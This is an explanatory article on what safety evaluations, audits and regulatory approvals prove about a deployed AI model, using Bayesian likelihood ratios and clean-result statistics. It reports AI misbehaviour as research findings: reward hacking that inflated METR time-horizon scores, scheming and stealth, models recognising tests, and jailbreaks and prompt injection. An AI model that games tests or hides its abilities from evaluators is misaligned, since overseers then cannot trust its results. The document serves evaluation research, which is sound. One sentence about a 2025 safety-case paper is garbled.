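# What safety evaluations, independent audits and regulatory approvals show about a deployed AI model

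## The three kinds of check and how a pass counts as evidence

Safety evaluations, independent audits and regulatory approvals are three kinds of check that a company can cite as grounds for trusting an AI model. An evaluation tests or measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do once someone gets round its safeguards. In an audit, an independent party examines a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A regulatory approval is a decision by a public authority, or by a body it empowers, that a company may market a product or that people may use it.

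*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, although these exercises differ in their goals and in how much control the company keeps over them. Readers who know only that a model "passed" therefore still lack most of the important information, especially how likely a bad model would have been to pass too.

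### From training to release

Suppose a developer wants to sell a language model called Heron to the public as a chatbot and to hospitals as a diagnostic aid. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model. They collect and clean a great deal of data, train a base model on it for weeks or months, and then refine that model for use. In the strict sense, the model is the resulting set of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

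Customers use a model's weights only as part of a deployed system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, filters that block some requests and answers, tools such as web search, and monitoring of what users do. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The developer is responsible for securing the weights, decides what counts as safe enough, and can change any part of the system at any time.

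The developer's staff test Heron first. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with graded answers, and they red-team the model by looking for prompts that make it behave badly. For the most serious concerns, they may run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people, because a model may give correct information that people could also have found with any search engine. The developer publishes its results in a system card, a document that describes the new model and its risks. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

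Outside organizations also run evaluations, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, while a select few got early or deeper access. Evaluators' findings may appear in a separate report or in the company's own system card, sometimes without the evaluator's name. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats this kind of assessment separately from auditing and regulatory compliance. It regards outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement, because internal teams know their systems best.

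Auditors have a wider remit than testers. Heron's auditors would take statements that the company has made, for instance that it tested the same version it released, and go through logs, internal records and staff interviews to find out whether they are true. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, and they want audits to combine it with evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors then write an audit report, which sets out what they examined, what they concluded and why, under what conditions the conclusion holds, and at what assurance level, meaning a stated grade of how much confidence it deserves. (Usage varies here too. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report* allows for internal audits, which lack the independence that outsiders usually have in mind when they hear the word.)

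Regulatory approval, where it is required, comes last. The chatbot may not need it. In September 2026, a government body that approves AI systems before release was still one proposal among several in CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The hospital product is more likely to need approval, because medical software commonly requires permission before sale. Officials, or an accredited body acting for them, examine the company's file and issue a certificate or authorisation. Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, defines approval as permission to market or use something for stated purposes or under stated conditions. A note to the entry adds that approval can rest either on meeting specified requirements or on completing specified procedures, which a company can do even if its product is mediocre.

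### The claim behind a pass

A pass supports a safety claim, which is an exact statement that names a system, a harm, the conditions of use and a period. It never supports "safety" in general. Suppose Heron's developer issues a press release that makes three statements: Heron gives no novice real help with a pathogen, the company ran the tests it described, and the hospital product meets the legal requirements.

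The pathogen claim is about the world, and it is the hardest to support. CSET uses the same concern, that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon, to show how evaluators turn a concern into a measurement. They narrow it to an outcome, such as the model supplying technically sound protocols, and then to something they can measure, such as a score on a biology benchmark or the time testers save in planning. Because nobody carries out the attack, each measurement is only a proxy for the harm.

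The claim about testing can be true of a dangerous model, because the tests may have been weak, or they may have been good and produced alarming results. The legal claim depends on what the law requires, and a law on medical devices may not mention pathogens. An auditor who confirms that the company ran its tests as described does remove one reason to doubt the pathogen claim, which is that the company might have misreported its results. But this helps only to the extent that the tests were good.

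How well a pass supports a claim also depends on whether the claim is about the model weights or the deployed system. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after pre-release testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Those companies had to base their case for safety on the deployed system rather than on what the model was unable to do. A test of the model without its filters is poor evidence about a system that relies on them for protection. A test of the filtered product also shows little about what someone could do with stolen weights. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company from one component in isolation.

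Even careful developers find it hard to state a claim exactly. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months on it. They praised its unusual openness, but they found every part of the claim loose:

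- **System.** They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- **Harm.** The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- **Conditions.** "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees.
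- **Period.** They wanted an account of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid, especially as the developer would be working to improve some of the very abilities whose absence the case relied on.

The reviewers judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed. They judged that the same tests gave only weak support to the broader claim that the model lacks such stealth in deployment.

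### How far a pass should move belief

To reach those judgements, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. Put as a number, the answer is the likelihood ratio of a pass: the probability of a pass if the safety claim is true, divided by the probability of a pass if it is false. The other ingredient is the prior odds, meaning how likely the claim seemed before the check. Bayes' rule joins them:

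odds after the pass = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the pass

Suppose experience with similar models puts the odds that the claim about Heron is true at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Here, a model is "sound" if the claim is true of it and "flawed" if it is not. The table shows how passing each of three invented checks would change those odds.

| Check | Sound models that pass | Flawed models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a pass | Probability after a pass |
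|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 7.6 to 1 | about 88% |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 19 | 76 to 1 | about 98.7% |
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like Heron, 800 are sound and 200 are flawed. The lenient check passes 760 of the sound ones and 100 of the flawed ones, so 760 of the 860 that pass are sound. The strict check also passes 760 sound models, but only 10 flawed ones.

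A developer with a sound model has a 95% chance of passing either the lenient or the strict check. The checks differ only in how often flawed models pass, which press releases about a pass seldom mention. A failure can also be stronger evidence than a pass. Under the lenient check, a sound model fails 5% of the time and a flawed one 50%, so a failure divides the odds that a model is sound by ten. For Heron, that lowers the probability of being sound from 80% to about 29%, whereas a pass on the same check raised it by eight points.

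Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to attacks on a model's safeguards, again with invented figures. If a red team's method draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, then getting none from Heron raises the odds that Heron is safe ninefold. If the method also succeeds against 85% of safe models, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and if it succeeds against 90% of both kinds, the result is no evidence at all. How informative a red team's failure is therefore depends as much on the method's success rate against safe models as on its rate against unsafe ones. Real tests can also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues note that some benchmarks become saturated, meaning that many models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them well.

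The prior deserves some suspicion of its own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper on *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025)

Confidence after a test may be high simply because it was high before, and the test may have added little. The paper therefore proposes judging evidence by the change from prior to posterior. A reader who starts at 99 to 1 will still be 99% sure after the empty check, and may wrongly credit the check. A reader who starts at even odds reaches about 66% after a pass on the lenient check and 95% after a pass on the strict one.

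Real checks rarely come with pass rates for sound and flawed models. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numerical ratios partly for this reason, and also because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and carried over to deployment. They used five verbal grades instead. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, though the outputs were not directly useful. These problems are a good reason to avoid precise figures, but one can often still judge whether a flawed model would probably have passed without settling whether the probability is 40% or 50%.

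### Checks that make models safer

Checks change models as well as providing information about them. Bogen lists changing companies' behaviour as a goal of assessment, separate from understanding a system or judging whether it is adequate. This can happen through deterrence, when a developer takes more care because a check is coming, or through repair, when the developer fixes a flaw that a check found.

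Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that identified safety issues, which developers then addressed before release. They suggest more tentatively that the prospect of independent review may encourage developers to invest earlier in protective measures. Requiring audits does not guarantee either effect. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT says it appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

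A check's deterrent effect changes the prior. If developers submit better models because they expect a check, so that 90% are sound instead of 80%, the prior odds rise to 9 to 1, and a pass on the lenient check raises the probability that a model is sound to about 94.5%. The check's likelihood ratio is still 1.9. Anyone whose prior already includes the deterrent effect should not count it again when a model passes.

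A pass can be weaker evidence when developers may rework a failed model and submit it again. Of the 1,000 models given the lenient check, 40 sound models and 100 flawed ones fail on the first attempt. Suppose that the 40 sound models pass on the second attempt, and that developers truly fix 60 of the flawed ones but merely train the other 40 to pass the test. Now all 1,000 models have passed, and 860 of them are sound. The check has done some good, because 60 fewer flawed models reach the public. But a customer who knows only that Heron eventually passed should be 86% confident that it is sound, slightly less than the 88% that a first-time pass would justify. For a model that passed only on the second attempt, the figure is about 71%, so a customer would do well to ask how many attempts Heron needed.

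## What a clean evaluation result proves

Suppose Heron's developer sends the model 520 harmful requests, and Heron refuses every one. This is a clean result, meaning that the testers observed no harmful output or dangerous capability. The developer might report a harm rate of 0%, but the result is compatible with a range of harm rates, because a model that fails only occasionally can also refuse all 520 requests.

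### How often a flawed model comes out clean

Let p be the probability that Heron answers a test prompt harmfully. The probability of a harmless answer is then 1 − p, and if the prompts are independent, the probability of n harmless answers in a row is

(1 − p)^n

When p is higher than the developer would accept, a clean result is a false certification, and the formula gives its probability. Kaur applies the formula to tests of various sizes, including AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on a test of 520 prompts.

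| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To keep the risk of false certification below 5%, a developer needs about 299 prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, about 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000, and almost 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Of the eight published test suites Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, which is too few for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

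The same formula shows which harm rates a clean result makes implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, which is very close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. The exact upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, for 520 clean prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

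Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is hardly any evidence that the new one is safer.

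A 95% bound of 0.57% means that a model with a higher harm rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that Heron's harm rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when testers have seen no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reworked the contrast-agent example for someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that person should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. Supposedly neutral priors can give limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. The paper recommends stating the prior openly, which is good advice for AI developers too, since they may be tempted to base their confidence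 in a new model on an older one that differs from it in important ways.

The number of failures affects the public, as well as the rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures will happen. Suppose Heron receives 10 million requests a day of the kind its developer tested. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would give 100 harmful answers a day, although a model with that rate has a 99.5% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. Whether 100 a day is tolerable depends on whether the answers are merely rude or would help someone make a weapon.

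### How far a clean result moves the odds

The likelihood ratio of a clean result also depends on how often an acceptable model would achieve it. Kaur compares a flawed model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. If their harm rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the acceptable model gets a clean result on 520 prompts 77.1% of the time and the flawed one 59.4% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.30. (Kaur divides the other way and gets 0.77.) If the odds that Heron is acceptable were 4 to 1 before the test, a clean result raises them to 5.2 to 1, or from a probability of 80% to 84%.

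The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the unacceptable model's harm rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable model's is 1 in 200, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 13.7, which raises the probability that Heron is acceptable from 80% to about 98%. However, the acceptable model would produce a clean result only about 7% of the time. A developer that required one would reject most acceptable models, so for common harms it makes more sense to set a maximum number of failures.

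Kaur calculates how many clean prompts a developer would need to reach a given likelihood ratio, again assuming that the acceptable model fails half as often:

| Harm rate of the flawed model | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
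| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds when the flawed model's harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and find other kinds of evidence. She leaves open whether help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

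The likelihood ratio a developer needs before release depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing a flawed model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is then justified once the odds that the model is acceptable reach 100 to 1. Starting from even odds, the developer needs a likelihood ratio of 100. Starting from Heron's 4 to 1, it needs 25, which takes about 6,400 clean prompts if the flawed rate is 1 in 1,000. If releasing a flawed model were ten times worse still, the developer would need only about 4,600 more prompts, but if the harm were ten times as rare, it would need about 64,000 in total.

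If a flawed model causes harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a single failure in the 520 prompts multiplies the odds that Heron is flawed by 1.54. That is stronger evidence than a clean result, which multiplies the odds that Heron is acceptable by 1.30. For rarer harms, with the flawed rate still twice the acceptable rate, the gap widens as the failure's factor approaches 2 and the clean result's approaches 1. The clean result becomes the stronger evidence when the flawed rate exceeds about 1 in 750 for a test of 520 prompts, or about 1 in 144,000 for a test of 100,000.

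Kaur presents this as a case of a clean result outweighing a failure, but the single failure in 520 prompts is evidence against Heron only if a flawed model would fail on fewer than about 1 in 375 prompts. If a flawed model would fail on 1 in 100, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure is also evidence that Heron is acceptable, with a likelihood ratio of 6.8.

The discussion so far concerns how often Heron fails. If the claim is instead that Heron can never produce a certain output, one reproducible failure is nearly enough to disprove it, while a clean result on a rare harm provides very little evidence for it.

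### Red teams and positive controls

A skilled red team can gather evidence about rare harms much faster than a benchmark can. Kaur's more discriminating red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so if it fails to break a model in one campaign, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If unsafe models have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and safe ones 1 in 2,000, a developer would need about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to change the odds as much.

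Repeated campaigns only slowly make up for a team's poor ability to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Five failed campaigns in a row by the team that also breaks 85% of safe models have a combined likelihood ratio of only 7.6, less than that of a single failure by the more discriminating team. A reader therefore needs to know how often a team breaks safe models, which a developer leaves out if it quotes only an attack success rate of 90%.

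In this calculation, a trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends Heron 100 messages, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

To learn how often a red team would catch a flawed model, developers need a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Heron's developer could train a copy of the model to help with pathogens when someone asks indirectly, and see how often the team discovers this. If the team succeeds in 6 of 20 campaigns, its detection power is about 30%, and a flawed model would get a clean result about 70% of the time. Even if sound models always get clean results, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is then only about 1.4. With 18 successes in 20,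 the ratio would be 10.

According to Kaur, developers often build suitable control models but almost never publish how their tests performed on them. Developers also need to estimate how often the team would break an acceptable model, which is harder because nobody can be certain which models are acceptable. A cautious developer would assume a high rate, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The control must also resemble the real model, which it may not if, for example, only the real model detects that it is being tested.

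### Assumptions behind the numbers

Kaur's results depend on several assumptions. She takes the harm rates as given, partly from published estimates, and the answer changes with the rates being compared. The likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts rises from 1.30 to 1.68 if a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is compared with one that never fails. Her calculations also hold the scoring rule fixed. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 appears to have a rate of 1 in 2,000, and it gets through 520 prompts with no recorded failure 77% of the time. Finally, a bound on the harm rate for test prompts applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones, and her own comparison with real conversations gives reason to doubt that they do.

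She also assumes that the prompts are independent, though test writers often produce many of them from one template. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by a "design effect":

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how similar the model's answers are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If Heron's 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 153. The rule of three gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and prefers statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

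An evaluation can include many runs but few independent samples. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, ran about 3.5 million simulated episodes to study a fault detector for an automated decision system. Episodes involving the same component were not independent, so they based their estimate of the false alarm rate on the 20 components the detector had monitored. There were no false alarms, but with a sample of 20 the upper bound on the rate was still 13.9%. They also recorded 17 of 72 combinations of component and operating condition as lacking enough data to evaluate. Counting those as clean would have treated missing evidence as good performance.

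Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get round their safeguards. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A clean result with one answer per prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when many users ask the same thing, or when one user keeps trying.

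Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the same researchers developed a method based on importance sampling that needs far fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

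*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model towards harmful outputs to obtain a rigorous lower bound on their probability. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because aligned models rarely produce such outputs.

Kaur says that her limit on rare harms would shift if someone found a search method that needed far fewer trials, and importance sampling partly achieves this. But Angell and colleagues' version requires access to the model's internals, and they checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which cannot confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. It also finds rare answers to prompts that testers already have, which may not include the prompt that matters. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. However, the researchers found that their estimates for one set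 of requests could predict average and worst-case harm on untested requests.

### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

A clean result means different things in different types of evaluation. In a capability evaluation, it means the model could not do the dangerous task. In a safeguard evaluation, it means attackers could not get the model or system to help them. In a behaviour evaluation, it means the model did not misbehave when it had the opportunity.

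The formulas above apply most directly to behaviour evaluations, which measure how often something happens. For safeguards, (1 − p)^n can also give the chance that an attacker fails on all n attempts, where p is the chance of success on each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of attacks in an internal test of prompt injection, in which text from a third party carries hidden instructions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. Another of OpenAI's tests counts the model as successful at a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them, which is closer to what a defender faces against a persistent attacker.

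Capability evaluations raise a different difficulty. In 2024, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, argued that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. If a model carries out a cyberattack in a test, it can carry out cyberattacks of at least that difficulty. If it fails, the conclusion that it is safe depends on three further premises, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, wanted regulators to make developers state and defend:

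1. **The evaluators have considered every relevant threat.** They may overlook a route to harm that an attacker, or the model itself, would find.
2. **The test task is a necessary step towards the harm.** A model that fails the task might still reach the same end by another path.
3. **The evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.** Better tools or further training might turn failure into success, as when a new set-up raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

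In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) applied the argument differently to misuse and to autonomous AI. To rule out misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart thought this possible in principle, provided that evaluators have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, and that nobody steals the weights. To rule out harm by a misaligned model acting alone, evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limits, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way for evaluators to know that they had. Similarly, they argued that a test that tempts a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment, but that good behaviour doesn't prove alignment, because the model may have recognised the test.

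Kaur replies to critics who conclude from such problems that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. She shows that a clean result from a moderately sized test is substantial evidence when the harm is common enough. This is correct, but her calculation concerns how often a model causes harm under a particular testing method, while Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with what it could do under any method. On that question Kaur agrees with them, since she gives a clean result for a rare harm a likelihood ratio of about 1.

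The word "cannot" is still too strong if it means that failing to find a capability is no evidence that the model lacks it. If a method reveals a capability in 90% of the control models that have it, then finding nothing in Heron is good evidence, though not proof, that Heron lacks the capability. This inference depends on having good controls. Developers can make them for abilities that people already understand, such as following a known laboratory protocol. They have no obvious way to make one for an ability that no human has, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument is most persuasive for such abilities.

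### What developers report

A reader can apply these methods only if developers publish what they counted and what result would have changed their conclusion. Kaur reviewed nine accounts of AI models published from 2023 to 2025. They gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials for only one measure. For that measure, Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a worrying response to 4 of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, but readers could calculate only a rate per prompt.

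Thresholds were often missing too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting checklist. None of the reports specified what findings would overturn its conclusions about the model's capabilities, gave an example question from its biology and chemistry benchmarks, or fully described how the testers had tried to elicit the model's best performance. Such details can change what a result appears to show. On an easier version of a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's makers ran the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

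By September 2026, some system cards contained explicit thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists them for three kinds of automated biology test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a virology quiz on which experts averaged 0.221. It stayed below the threshold only on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens on that test. The lower of two levels of concern required all 10, so a model could succeed with nine and still not reach it. Anthropic doubts that scores on this test reflect biological reality and plans to drop it.

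Anthropic did not treat these results as clean. It assumed that the model could significantly help someone with basic training produce a known weapon, and it kept the corresponding safeguards. It also concluded that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. This more reassuring conclusion is a judgement based on weaknesses such as poor strategy and a lack of original ideas, and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about it.

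Developers still report sample sizes less consistently than thresholds. The summary of Anthropic's card states that the model worked around certain controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but does not give the number of completions. In ten million, that could mean almost a thousand cases. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its jailbreak tests, from which a reader can estimate the sample size, but the accompanying text does not state the number of prompts. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 200 independent requests, the 95% interval around 91.5% would run from roughly 87% to 95%; with 2,000, from about 90% to 93%.

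Comparisons between models need larger samples than many developers use. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100. AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 23% chance. OpenAI's card contains one much larger comparison, a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models attempted every task and the tasks were independent, a sample of that size could reliably detect a halving from a rate as low as about 1 in 1,500. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

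## Why a result may not carry over to the deployed model

Heron's developer can learn more about how Heron behaves in a test by using a larger sample. To draw conclusions about what customers will see, the developer also has to assume that the testers brought out the model's full abilities, that the score measured what it was meant to measure, that the test environment worked, that the test prompts resembled customers' requests, that Heron behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test, and that the released version is the one that was tested.

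Even a small chance that one of these assumptions is false limits how much a pass can prove. The strict check described earlier passes 95% of sound models and 5% of flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the result does not carry over, in which case flawed models pass as often as sound ones. Flawed models then pass 14% of the time (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), and the likelihood ratio falls to 6.8. A pass raises the probability that Heron is sound from 80% to 96.4%, instead of to 98.7%. Adding prompts hardly helps, because even if the check caught every flawed model whenever the result carried over, the ratio would be only 10, which is 1 divided by the chance that the result does not carry over. A developer who needs a ratio of 100 must be at least 99% sure that the result carries over.

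### Elicitation and computing budget

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. On long tasks, testers can miss an ability because of the harness they choose (the software that supplies the model's tools and memory) or the cap they set on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest cap, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

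AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete the range with a larger budget, so a failure would have been no evidence that a model lacked the skill.

Token caps cut off the longest tasks first. On the cyber and software tasks that AISI analysed, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human time, that they can complete with an 80% success rate) rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million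 tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so a cap that was adequate for last year's model may make test results badly understate what this year's model can do.

Low limits can still be useful. AISI kept the 2.5 million limit in its earlier work because recent models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A fixed limit also makes models easier to compare. OpenAI's playbook calls for evaluators to state whether they are comparing models or making a claim about what a model can do. A comparison needs the same set-up for every model, while a claim about what a model can do needs the strongest set-up that a capable user could be expected to build.

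When more tokens stop improving a model's score, the model may have reached its limit, or a cap on turns or time may be holding it back, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the plateau probably reflects the models' actual limits, because every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Heron's developer should therefore worry more about under-elicitation when testing for hacking skills than when testing medical advice.

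An attacker who can try repeatedly may also succeed even if most attempts fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. For this reason, OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. The results of safeguard tests similarly depend on how long testers keep trying. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. If they had stopped a few hours earlier, they might have reported that they found none.

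How much effort an evaluation needs depends on the safety claim. For a claim about misuse, the standard is the effort attackers can afford. Tokens get cheaper, so an attack that is too expensive today may be affordable in two years. A claim that relies on attackers' limited budgets should therefore have an expiry date.

### Cheating, refusals and faulty scores

A model can also score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours at a 50% success rate. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

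The correction itself requires judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and has several people review them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating, as METR (2026) reported:

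| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

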